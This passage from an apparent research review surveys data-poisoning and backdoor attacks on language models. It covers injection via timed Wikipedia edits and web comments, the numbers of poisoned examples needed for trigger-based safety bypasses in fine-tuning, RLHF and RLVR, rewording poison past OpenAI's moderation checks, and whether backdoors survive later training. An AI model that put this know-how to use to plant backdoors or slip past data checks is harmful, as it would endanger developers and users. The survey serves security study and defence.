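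It also makes the original result for beliefs look less secure. Zhang and colleagues found a consistent bias after both SFT and DPO in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two teams used different fine-tuning data, base corpora and numbers of comparisons, and any of these could explain the different results. The disagreement does show that a behaviour can persist through one clean post-training recipe and almost vanish in another, so whether it survives SFT depends partly on the particular SFT used.

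### Could an attacker plant this much text?

Zhang and colleagues defended their 0.1% rate with an estimate from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). Developers who want Wikipedia's text normally download one of its regular snapshots. If a malicious edit is live when the snapshot process reaches the article, the snapshot keeps it, even if an editor reverts it soon afterwards.

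Carlini and colleagues used public records, without making any edits, to estimate how closely an attacker could predict when each article is copied and how quickly editors undo bad changes. They found that an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour on average, and that roughly 32% of reversions take longer than that. They combined cautious versions of these estimates article by article and calculated that 6.5% of malicious edits would end up in the snapshot.

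The 6.5% figure is a success rate per edit, averaged over the whole encyclopedia. To poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia, an attacker would have to edit every article once, or around six million edits. Carlini and colleagues say that limits on editing speed and bans on IP addresses would probably prevent anyone from reaching that share. But to get only 250 poisoned documents into a snapshot, an attacker would need about 3,800 edits at the same success rate, which is a lot but not implausible.

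Zhang and colleagues then multiply 6.5% by Wikipedia's share of the OLMo pretraining data, which they give as 4.3%, to estimate that an attacker could reach 0.27% of the corpus. Souly and colleagues repeat the figure. But 4.3% is too high. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), which documents the corpus, lists Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks at 4.3 billion of 3,059 billion tokens, or 0.14%. Groeneveld and colleagues got the same share using a different tool to count tokens. Someone seems to have read 4.3 billion as 4.3%. The corrected share of the corpus that an attacker could reach is about 0.009%, some thirty times lower, although it would be higher for a developer who gives Wikipedia extra weight in training.

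How much the correction matters depends on whether an attack's success is determined by the share of training data that is poisoned or by the total amount. A rate of 0.009% is about nine times the rate at which gibberish persisted, but only about a tenth of the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues used for the other three attacks, so Wikipedia alone could not supply the rate they tested. However, 6.5% of Wikipedia is about 280 million tokens, nearly three times the amount they planted. If the total amount determines success for the other behaviours, as Souly and colleagues found for gibberish, the correction offers little protection, though the six million edits remain a serious obstacle.

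Wikipedia could also defend against these timed edits. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order over a full day, which they estimated would protect about 89.5% of them. Another option is to hold each copy for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. The researchers reported the problem and the proposed defences to Wikipedia before publishing.

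Graf and colleagues looked at the rest of the web. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies the chances that planted text gets through three stages:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured}) \times P(\text{not filtered})$$

Each probability is conditional on the previous stage succeeding. For comments, their product is the 0.13% chance per page, which is why 250 poisoned documents required 190,000 attempts. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and replaced real comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of the pages.

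The filters removed most of the poisoned pages, mostly because the pages were messy or in other languages. Rule-based checks kept 28.8% of them, language checks kept 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left, for an overall survival rate of 5.5%. Pages with their original, harmless comments survived only slightly more often, at 7.2%, so the planted text made little difference.

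Graf and colleagues' estimate probably overstates an attacker's chances. It counts every page with comments as open to injection, but in their survey of comment platforms only about 23% of such pages accepted comments without an account. If an attacker could use only those, the chance per page would fall to about 0.03%, and poisoning 250 pages would take more than 800,000 attempts. The researchers acknowledge that spam protection that doesn't show up in a saved copy of a page would lower the chance further.

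They also note that 0.13% of Common Crawl is a larger share of documents than all of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in a recent corpus. But a comment of under 40 words is a small part of a page. Based on the figures in Soldaini and colleagues' paper, the average web page in Dolma has about 660 tokens, so commenting successfully on 0.13% of pages would poison roughly 0.01% of the tokens. That is close to the corrected figure for Wikipedia, and again enough to reach the gibberish dose but not 0.1%.

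Advertising was not a workable way to poison Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots there and found no text advertisements, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code.

### Which kinds of poison filters catch

Zhang and colleagues expected some of the four attacks to be easier to filter out than others. A perplexity filter could catch gibberish, and a toxicity filter could catch some of the safety-bypass documents. The researchers thought most filters would miss the documents for prompt leakage and belief manipulation, because these are written in ordinary English.

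How much a toxicity filter catches depends on how strictly the developer sets it. Soldaini and colleagues tried two thresholds on Dolma's web pages, a strict one that removed about 30% of the text and a lenient one that removed about 6%. Models trained on the strictly filtered text generally did better, but the team chose the lenient setting because it needed enough data. Wikipedia articles did not go through the toxicity filter, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so harmful text planted there would have avoided it.

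When developers have a model rewrite web text, the effect again depends on the kind of poison. Graf and colleagues tested all four kinds, using an OpenAI model to paraphrase each paragraph.

| Poison | What had to survive | Share of documents in which it did |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Trigger and garbled text | 1.2% |
| Prompt leakage | Word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |
| Safety bypass | Trigger | 6.7% |
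| Safety bypass | Harmful answer | 70.0% |
| Belief manipulation | The planted claim | 65.3% |

Prompt leakage does much worse here than Zhang and colleagues' expectation suggests. Its text is fluent, but what it teaches depends on exact repetition, which a paraphrase destroys. In the safety-bypass documents, most of the harmful answers survived rewriting but the trigger usually did not, so nothing in the rewritten text would teach a model to connect those answers to the attacker's phrase. The model might still learn some harmful behaviour, but it would appear without the trigger, so ordinary safety tests can find it.

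The chat format that Zhang and colleagues used also gives the poison away, since labels for the user's and assistant's turns are easy to search for. Graf and colleagues removed these labels from the belief poison. Before SFT, the unlabelled poison worked about as well as the labelled kind. After SFT, the 1.3B model trained on labelled poison still leaned 2.6 points towards the attacker's choice, while the one trained on unlabelled poison showed no lean.

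## Safety bypass planted in fine-tuning examples

Zhang and colleagues' safety bypass may have failed because their models could not write a coherent harmful answer. Fine-tuning experiments avoid this problem by starting with a model already trained as an assistant, so the poisoned examples only have to teach it when to stop refusing harmful requests.

In the second half of their study, Souly and colleagues tested whether poisoned fine-tuning examples could plant a safety bypass in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 assistant. They repeated the experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

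### What the models trained on

Each training set contained ordinary requests paired with helpful answers, harmful requests paired with refusals, and poisoned examples, in which a harmful request includes the trigger and gets a harmful answer. The refusals teach the model to keep refusing harmful requests when the trigger is absent. Each set had as many refusals as poisoned examples, so a set of n examples with β poisoned ones had n − 2β ordinary ones. The table shows what sets of three sizes would contain with 50 poisoned examples each.

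| Total examples | Poisoned | Refused | Harmless | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 900 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 50 | 9,900 | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 50 | 50 | 99,900 | 0.05% |

The harmful requests came from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should refuse, and from a language model that wrote similar ones. The researchers kept only requests that the target model refused before fine-tuning, and removed training requests that resembled test requests. A model that complies at test time must therefore have learned to do so from the fine-tuning data and generalised beyond the requests it saw.

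GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, judged whether each reply complied or refused. The researchers trained Llama on each set once and repeated every combination five times.

### A hundred times more clean data makes little difference

When the poisoned examples were scattered at random, Llama's attack success rate (ASR) rose with the number of poisoned examples, along almost the same curve whether the set held 1,000 or 100,000 examples. GPT-3.5-turbo showed the same pattern but needed more poisoned examples than Llama to reach a high ASR. Souly and colleagues could not explain the difference because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning method.

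This partly answers the question Anthropic left open. The number of poisoned examples needed stays constant for a safety bypass as well as for gibberish, at least when the attacker poisons the fine-tuning of a capable assistant.

However, all the added clean data was harmless, and the number of refusals rose with the number of poisoned examples, so the experiment did not test whether thousands of extra refusals would weaken the backdoor. Extra refusals might even strengthen it. In one of Clarke and colleagues' experiments, a model fine-tuned on 5,000 poisoned examples alone never switched to German, but it did so in 72% of replies to triggered prompts once the researchers added 100,000 clean examples. Clean data had the strongest effect when it closely resembled the poison but lacked the trigger, and refusals of harmful requests fit that description well.

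With 100,000 clean examples, the model began to learn the switch only when the data also included about 500 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples contained no German, only lists of numbers written by a model instructed to answer in German, so the figure isn't comparable with counts of examples with explicit harmful answers.

Later fine-tuning studies disagree about how widely the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant as the dataset grows. The attack in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes a model reveal the private data it was fine-tuned on. With 100 poisoned examples, the rate of nearly word-for-word extraction stayed between 6.5% and 7.5% in one model, and around 6% in another, as the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples.

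Draganov and colleagues found the opposite for their attack, which makes a model bring up a chosen target. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, so success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. Both sets were 40% poisoned, far above the rates at which a constant count matters to an attacker. Each poisoned example also carries only a faint signal, and clean answers to similar prompts may compete with it directly.

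### An equation for the number of examples

Souly and colleagues also looked for formulas that describe their results. They used symbolic regression, in which a program builds many candidate equations from basic operations and keeps those that fit the data well. For the safety bypass in Llama, they chose

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the poison count. As β grows, 0.86^β shrinks towards zero, so the power of n approaches 1 and the ASR approaches 86%.

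To find the count for an ASR of 80%, divide both sides by 0.86 and take natural logarithms. This gives 0.86^β × ln n = 0.0723, or

$$\beta = \frac{\ln(0.0723 / \ln n)}{\ln 0.86}$$

For n = 1,000, ln n is 6.91 and β is about 30. For n = 100,000, ln n is 11.51 and β is about 34. The same steps give the counts for other targets.

| Target ASR | Poisoned examples at n = 1,000 | Poisoned examples at n = 100,000 |
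|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 17 | about 20 |
| 80% | about 30 | about 34 |
| 85% | about 42 | about 46 |

Whatever the target, a dataset 100 times larger requires only three or four more poisoned examples. The required number grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size.

The absolute numbers are much less reliable than this flatness. The paper warns that many functions fit equally well within the range studied, and that small changes to the data or the permitted operations lead to different equations. Its selection rule also required the formula to contain both n and β, so the presence of n is not in itself evidence that dataset size matters.

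The equation also fits poorly at high values. It can't exceed 86%, yet the model with 100 poisoned examples among 1,000 reached 96%. A target of 80% is close to the equation's limit, so a small error in that limit greatly changes the estimated number of poisoned examples needed.

The equation for teaching GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German is worse:

$$\text{ASR} = (2/n)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

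The equation predicts an ASR of 80% at about 32 poisoned examples for n = 1,000 and about 37 for n = 100,000. In the experiments, reaching 80% took between 50 and 90. At 50 examples, the equation predicts an ASR of about 95% or more. The paper reports an average error of less than one percentage point, which is hard to reconcile with a gap this large.

A third equation, for the Pythia pretraining runs, does not include n and reaches 80% when β is about 3. Those models needed about four fully poisoned batches, so β presumably counts batches in this equation, although the paper defines it as a number of examples.

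### Learning rate and order change the count

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, had a much larger effect than clean data. In the language-switching runs on GPT-3.5-turbo with 1,000 examples, exceeding an ASR of 80% took about 90 poisoned examples when OpenAI's learning-rate multiplier was 1, the lowest setting tested, and about 20 when it was 16, the highest. The safety bypass in Llama also took more poisoned examples at lower learning rates. A contractor who supplies examples usually doesn't choose the learning rate and may not know it, so a count such as 30 is not a reliable estimate for another training run.

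The order of the data also matters. The attack worked best when the poisoned examples were spread throughout training, as happens when a developer shuffles the dataset. When all the harmful examples came at the end, 100 or more poisoned ones were still very effective, but 20 were not. Fewer poisoned examples were enough if the model had first trained on 1,000 harmless examples instead of 10,000. If the learning rate fell steadily towards zero during training, as is common, poisoned examples at the end had almost no effect because the last updates were tiny.

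Poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning were mostly ineffective because the harmless examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor. But when there were only 20 poisoned examples, they had some effect at the start of training and none at the end. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but they suspect that harmless fine-tuning changes the model's weights in a way that makes the backdoor harder to learn. In their pretraining experiments, however, the amount of earlier clean training had no visible effect.

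### Teaching a model only to agree

The poisoned examples above contain harmful answers, which a developer's content filter might catch. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) tested whether the attack works without them. Each of their poisoned examples paired a harmful request containing the trigger with a single word of agreement. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, again with one ordinary refusal for each poisoned example.

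Between 20 and 50 poisoned examples were enough to make the models agree almost every time they saw the trigger. With more than about 50, they also gave a harmful answer in 60% to 80% of cases, compared with under 15% without the trigger. The threshold was about the same for both model sizes and all dataset sizes. Agreement varied little between repeated runs, but the rate of harmful answers varied much more.

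None of the training examples contained a harmful answer, so the models must have drawn on what they had learned before fine-tuning. This helps explain why a safety bypass needs so few examples at this stage. A capable assistant can already write the harmful answer, and the poisoned examples only have to stop it from refusing. Early in pretraining, a model can't yet write such answers and has no refusals to remove, so a count of 30 or 50 fine-tuning examples gives little idea of how many web pages an attacker would need to poison pretraining.

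Tan and colleagues also removed the harmful requests from the training data, so every poisoned example was an ordinary question followed by the word of agreement. The models still learned to agree, but they needed about 150 examples. The smaller Llama model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of requests with the trigger and about 5% without it. This backdoor is weak, but a check for harmful content would not flag any of its training data.

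GPT-3.5-turbo behaved differently. After about 50 examples, it almost always agreed and then stopped, giving practically no harmful answers. Tan and colleagues attribute this to stronger safety training. That may have been a factor, but the examples also taught the model to reply with a single word and stop. Souly and colleagues got GPT-3.5-turbo to comply with harmful requests by including full harmful answers in the poison, so the model is not generally protected against this kind of attack.

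### Are larger models easier to poison?

Souly and colleagues tested the safety bypass on only one size of Llama. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2025), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were poisoned. Each model saw at most 100 poisoned examples, five times each.

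The researchers used three kinds of poison. The first was harmful answers with no trigger, which weaken refusals for every user. The second was commentary hostile to Joe Biden, also without a trigger. Only the third was a backdoor, which makes the model write a security flaw into web code when the prompt states a particular year.

Bowen and colleagues scored each model before and after fine-tuning, then regressed the change in score on the logarithm of the parameter count, controlling for poisoning rate and model family. The last column of the table gives the effect of a tenfold increase in model size, calculated from the coefficients on the assumption that the logarithms are natural.

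| Poison | Range of the score | Coefficient after five passes | p-value | Effect of a tenfold larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0 to 1 | 0.063 | 0.001 | +0.15 |
| Political bias | −1 to 1 | 0.040 | 0.022 | +0.09 |
| Insecure code | −1 to 1 | 0.024 | 0.129 | +0.06 |

Larger models learned more from the same poisoned data, though the effect is modest and not statistically significant for the one true backdoor. Part of the effect for harmful answers may have little to do with poisoning, because specific and convincing answers score higher, and a larger model will probably write better answers once it stops refusing. Bowen and colleagues included quality on purpose, because misuse requires a model that both complies and can give useful answers. But the score can't show whether a larger model needs fewer examples before it stops refusing.

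One family, Google's Gemma-2, showed the reverse trend, with larger versions learning less. Without it, the size effect after five passes is significant for all three kinds of poison. Excluding a family after seeing the results can bias the analysis, so the researchers estimated the probability that the reversal was real, correcting for having picked out Gemma-2 afterwards. It was 96% for harmful answers, over 99.9% for political bias and 64% for code. Bowen and colleagues suggest in the extended version of the paper, first released in 2024, that the cause may be distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Alternatively, the smallest Gemma-2 model may be unusually vulnerable, which would make the larger ones look robust by comparison.

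The extended version also tests whether the effect of model size weakens at lower poisoning rates and finds no consistent sign that it does. But the lowest non-zero rate was 0.5%, and every dataset was the same size, so the number of poisoned examples always rose in step with their share of the data. The open models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which uses less compute by training only a small set of added parameters, and full fine-tuning might give different results.

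A later paper, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), measured the required count more directly. A reliable backdoor, meaning an ASR of at least 90%, took 23 poisoned examples in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and 15 in the 7-billion-parameter version. The experiment covered only these two models, and the figure for the larger one comes from three training runs. Together with the similar thresholds Tan and colleagues found at 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, these results suggest that a larger model needs about as many poisoned examples as a small one, or somewhat fewer. Among these fine-tuning experiments, only the Gemma-2 results suggest that size protects a model.

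Bowen and colleagues also poisoned four OpenAI models, in a rare comparison of different behaviours at equal doses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 learned a moderate amount of harmful compliance, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored close to the maximum for political bias. Only GPT-4o mini learned the insecure-code backdoor, to a moderate degree, with 100 poisoned examples. These results suggest that insecure code is harder to teach than harmful compliance. However, the trigger could explain the difficulty, because the code examples also required the model to tell one year from another, while the other two kinds of poison had no trigger.

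OpenAI's check on uploaded data let almost every poisoned dataset through, but its tests of the finished models blocked every version of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini trained on the harmful answers. The researchers then slightly altered the poison's wording, and a dataset with 100 altered examples among 5,000 passed both checks. The resulting GPT-4o refused only 4% of harmful requests with the same altered wording, compared with 94% before fine-tuning.

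### What clean training removes afterwards

When Souly and colleagues put all the harmful examples first, training on 100,000 harmless ones afterwards brought the attack success rate close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. A similar quantity of harmless data had almost no effect when it was mixed in with the poisoned examples. The constant number of poisoned examples is therefore the number needed to install the backdoor, and a developer who trains further on clean data may remove it.

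Those 100,000 examples contained no refusals, so they did not train the model directly against the backdoor. But some of the fall may reflect a general change in the model. Fine-tuning Llama without poison raised its refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding questions from 6% to 29%, and a model that refuses more often will probably refuse more triggered requests too. The same fine-tuning cut its score on an easy science test from 95% to 50%, partly because the model stopped answering multiple-choice questions in the expected form. A developer fine-tuning a commercial assistant would use more varied data, which might weaken the backdoor more slowly or more quickly.

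Other work also suggests that many fine-tuned safety bypasses are fragile. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes several kinds of planted backdoor that simple further safety training can remove. In tests reported in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a later defence cut the attack success rate of an earlier safety bypass in Llama-3.1-8B from 97.1% to 14.4%. However, a new bypass, designed by an attacker who controls the training process, survived.

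A contractor who can only submit examples has no such control. Poison in the SFT data would often have to survive DPO and RL. Neither Souly and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues tested their safety bypasses after those stages. The few dozen examples that install the behaviour may be far too few for it to survive this later training.

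## Safety bypass planted in human feedback and automatic rewards

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a safety bypass planted in SFT examples survives later training stages. About 90 poisoned examples among 24,500 gave the bypass an attack success rate above 90%. Clean training on human preferences, with either DPO or RL, then reduced that rate to nearly zero. An attacker who wants the bypass to last might therefore do better to poison the preference training itself.

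Reinforcement learning is awkward to poison because the model writes its own answers during training, so the attacker can't supply a harmful answer for it to copy. The attacker can only influence which prompts the model trains on and which of its answers score well. Two studies planted safety bypasses this way, but their results seem to conflict on how much poisoned data is needed. One attack had to poison about 5% of the training data, while the other needed 200 poisoned examples regardless of dataset size.

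### How human feedback becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score r. Training adjusts the scores to predict the human choices, on the assumption that

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

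Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by two points has an 88% chance.

In the second step, the chatbot answers many prompts and the reward model scores the answers. An RL algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the chatbot to maximise

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{distance from the starting model}$$

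where β sets how heavily the algorithm penalises change. A small gain in reward may not be worth the penalty.

Poison in the comparisons has to pass through both steps. Suppose the prankster takes a job as a rater, writes questions about Little Ambrick and always marks the more verse-like answer as better. The reward model may learn to score verse about the village highly. But the chatbot will learn to rhyme only if it is trained on questions about Little Ambrick, happens to answer some of them in verse, and receives enough extra reward to outweigh the penalty.

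### Reversing the reward model takes less poison than changing the chatbot

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a malicious rater with the roughly 42,500 harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF. In a random subset, they added a trigger to the prompt and swapped the labels so that the more harmful answer was marked as better. They then trained reward models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters and measured how often the safer answer got the higher score when the trigger was present.

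| Poisoned share | Poisoned comparisons | Accuracy with trigger, 7B | Accuracy with trigger, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | about 425 | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 30.4% | 31.4% |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 27.2% | 28.4% |

So poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to make the reward model wrong more often than right, but the chatbot was much harder to change. When Rando and Tramèr trained 7B and 13B chatbots against the poisoned 7B reward models, the safety bypass appeared only at 5% and grew stronger at 10%. They concluded that RLHF is surprisingly robust, and that poisoning 5% might be impractical for a real attacker.

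The tenfold gap somewhat exaggerates the protection that the second step, PPO, gives. An unpoisoned 7B reward model is right about 73% of the time, so a complete reversal would leave it right about 27% of the time. The 212 comparisons caused only two-thirds of that drop, so the chatbot would have received very mixed incentives. The reversal was nearly complete only at 4% or 5%, close to the poisoning rate at which the chatbot changed. PPO still seems to add some resistance, because at 4% the reward model was mostly reversed but the chatbot still behaved safely.

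Rando and Tramèr found no clear link between size and vulnerability, but the two model sizes they tested differ by less than a factor of two, and they asked for tests on larger models. Sanderson and colleagues later found that a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters completely resisted an attack that worked on models with 4 and 8 billion. That attack poisoned both the SFT examples and the reward model's comparisons, so it doesn't directly repeat Rando and Tramèr's experiment, but the result gives no reason to expect larger models to be safer.

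### Did the attack need 5%, or 2,100 comparisons?

Every run in Rando and Tramèr's study used the same dataset, so their result can't show whether the attack requires a fixed share of poisoned data (5%) or a fixed number of poisoned examples (about 2,100).

They infer from one comparison that the poisoning rate matters more than how many times the chatbot trains on poisoned prompts. At 3%, the attack failed after one pass of PPO and succeeded after two, but the bypass was still weaker than after one pass at 5%. This was despite the chatbot having trained on poisoned prompts about 2,550 times, compared with 2,130 times in the 5% run. But a second pass of PPO doesn't change the reward model, which 3% poison had reversed less thoroughly, and that alone could explain the weaker bypass.

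In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) provide some indirect evidence on the reward model. They planted comparisons that favoured answers praising or criticising a chosen company or group, without using a trigger. They added 3,500 comparisons to a dataset of 349,000 (1%) and 2,000 to a dataset of 44,000 (4.6%). The reward models trained on these datasets both scored the planted kind of answer higher than the originally preferred one in almost 90% of pairs. A much smaller share was enough in the larger dataset, but the comparison is uneven. Without the planted comparisons, the reward model for the larger dataset already scored such answers higher in 65% of pairs, compared with 22% for the smaller one.

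### Poisoning problems with an automatic checker

RL does not always need a reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model works on problems in subjects such as mathematics or programming, and a program checks the result. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several answers to each problem and compares their rewards:

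$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If every answer in the group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group.

Sanderson and colleagues describe GRPO as essentially robust to poisoned preference data because it uses no preference labels. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) poisoned the training problems instead. Each poisoned item combines an ordinary problem with a harmful request, and its instructions make the model lose the reward if it refuses. The checker is unchanged and evaluates only the solution to the problem. When some of the model's answers comply and others refuse, the compliant ones tend to score above the group's average, so training reinforces them.

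Guo and colleagues added 200 such items to 8,000 mathematics problems, 10,000 programming problems or 13,000 science questions, and trained several models for five passes over the data. The table shows the ASR for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter assistant.

| Training data | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.9% | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Clean problems only | 15.6% | 15.5% | 15.2% |
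| 200 poisoned items only | 66.5% | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Both | 67.1% | 61.9% | 64.3% |

The 200 items had almost the same effect alone as among thousands of clean problems. Guo and colleagues also varied the size of the mixed datasets and found that the attack's success stayed largely similar when the amount of backdoor data was constant. This matches the result for poisoned example answers, where the number needed also stayed constant, although the full datasets here differ in size by less than a factor of two.

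The poisoned model still improved at mathematics, and its safety score without the trigger was about the same as after clean training. Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the attack success rate rose by 43 to 67 percentage points, about 55 on average. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which reports an average safety loss of 73%.

### Why the two doses look so different

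Guo and colleagues compared three ways of planting a safety bypass. Fine-tuning needed only about 50 examples to match RLVR, and RLHF gave the weakest results. This gives some support to the obvious explanation, that the reward model between the poisoned data and the chatbot weakens the attack. But the reward model was not the only difference, because their RLHF attack flipped the labels on randomly chosen comparisons, whereas they had selected the RLVR items carefully.

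DPO tests this more directly because it trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a reward model. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) poisoned the same harmlessness data and found that randomly chosen poison had to make up about 4–5% of the data for DPO, much the same as for PPO. Sanderson and colleagues, by contrast, found that poisoning 1.5% of the DPO data, or about 640 comparisons, produced an ASR of 92.8% on the smallest Qwen3 model. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect unless the SFT data was also poisoned.

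That last finding also makes Rando and Tramèr's 5% figure less certain. They included the poisoned conversations in their SFT data for simplicity, although they say the attack works without doing so. If Sanderson and colleagues are right, an attacker who can poison only the comparisons may need more than 5%.

The choice of poisoned examples probably explains more of the difference. When Pathmanathan and colleagues picked the comparisons with the most influence on DPO, poisoning 0.5% of the data had roughly the same effect as poisoning 4–5% at random. That is about 212 comparisons, close to the 200 items in the RLVR study. Guo and colleagues also chose their examples from a larger pool, by testing candidates on other models and keeping those with the most varied outcomes. Without that final selection, the ASR on StrongREJECT fell from 72% to 53.5%. Without an earlier check that the candidates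 could produce a harmful answer and a correct solution together, it fell to 25.8%.

Selecting the right items is especially valuable with GRPO. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request in 1% of attempts. Only about 8% of groups of eight answers will then contain a compliant one, and the model learns nothing about complying from the other groups. If it complies half the time, more than 99% of groups will contain both compliance and refusal. A well-chosen item therefore has as much effect as many random ones. The 200 items are also used repeatedly, since five passes with eight answers each produce 8,000 scored answers.

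A real attacker would find it harder to choose examples this well. Pathmanathan and colleagues needed a copy of the target model trained on the clean data, and the most influential comparisons for Llama 2 barely overlapped with those for the other two models they tested. Guo and colleagues got around the problem by using Llama models to choose items that also worked on Qwen and Mistral models.

Differences in scoring widen the gap further. Rando and Tramèr had a clean reward model score the chatbot's answers to 224 prompts and looked for a clear shift towards harm when the trigger was present. They did not report an ASR. Guo and colleagues sampled eight answers per request and counted a success if any of them was harmful. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, their 67% success rate would mean about 13% per attempt. The real figure is probably higher because some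 requests succeed much more often than others, and the paper reports that the model's mean score for harmful behaviour rose from 0.05 to 0.35 after the attack.

The poisoned Qwen model's score also depends on the judge. On StrongREJECT requests, it scored 72%, 49% and 39.5% with three different automatic judges. Even without poisoning, the trigger raised the original model's average ASR over three benchmarks from 14% to about 23%. The poisoned model's average was 65%, so the training accounts for about 42 points of the rise.

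With such a lenient measure, Rando and Tramèr might have counted some of their chatbots poisoned at 3% or 4% as successes. *PoisonBench* (2024) also suggests that the effect of poisoned preferences builds gradually. It found that the logarithm of how often a model mentioned a planted name rose roughly linearly with the poisoning rate. If safety bypass behaves similarly, the "at least 5%" figure partly reflects the cutoff the researchers chose for success.

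The two results are compatible, because Guo and colleagues give reasonable evidence that the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant under RLVR, and Rando and Tramèr did not test this under RLHF. Poisoning does seem to take more examples when the training signal is indirect, rising from a few dozen example answers to a couple of hundred well-chosen RL problems or roughly two thousand random comparisons. It is still unclear how much of that increase comes from the reward model.

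### Does a bypass planted by RL last longer?

A bypass that needs more poison to install may still be harder to remove. Guo and colleagues compared SFT and RLVR backdoors in a 3-billion-parameter model, each planted with 200 examples. Briefly fine-tuning the model on 100 clean examples as a defence cut the SFT backdoor's ASR from 78.8% to 23.5%, but the RLVR backdoor's only from 68.9% to 61.0%. The researchers suggest that RL changes how the model decides what to do, while SFT teaches a shallower association. The evidence comes from one small model, and the defence involves much less training than a full stage of post-training.

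RL is also often the last stage, so the bypass may undergo no further training. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* that even clean RL can strengthen a dormant backdoor from an earlier stage, provided the earlier poison was strong enough.

### Who could tamper with the data?

As Hu and colleagues point out, a stranger who publishes web pages can't reach post-training data. Rando and Tramèr's attacker is a paid rater. In the HH-RLHF project, raters both wrote the prompts and judged the answers. To poison 5% of that dataset, one rater would have to supply about 2,100 comparisons, or several would have to work together. Giving the two tasks to different people would make the attack harder.

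Developers who use public datasets are more exposed to poisoning. Baumgärtner and colleagues note that many reuse published comparisons because new ones are expensive, and Guo and colleagues imagine an attacker adding poisoned problems to an RLVR training set. Companies that buy private data still depend on their suppliers. Fortune (2026) reported a security breach at Mercor, a start-up that provides training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The breach may have exposed data, which is very different from altering it, but it shows that private data isn't necessarily safe from intruders.

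Ordinary users may have some influence too. OpenAI said that a 2025 update to ChatGPT added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that someone who can only write prompts and vote on the answers could teach 7-billion-parameter models false facts with a few hundred interactions. They did not test a safety bypass, and a large company collects far more votes than their experiments contained. Whether that volume offers protection again depends on whether an attacker needs a certain number of votes or a certain share of them. Some users already reward harmful answers without planning an attack. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a logged conversation in which a user responded positively to a model's jailbroken replies.

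The RLVR attack needs far fewer examples, but a reviewer would find them much more easily. Its triggers are long sets of instructions, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge are easier to detect. A harmful request also looks out of place beside a mathematics problem. In harmlessness comparisons, reviewers expect harmful prompts and raters often disagree, so a swapped label can pass for an honest mistake.

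## Insecure suggestions from code completion models

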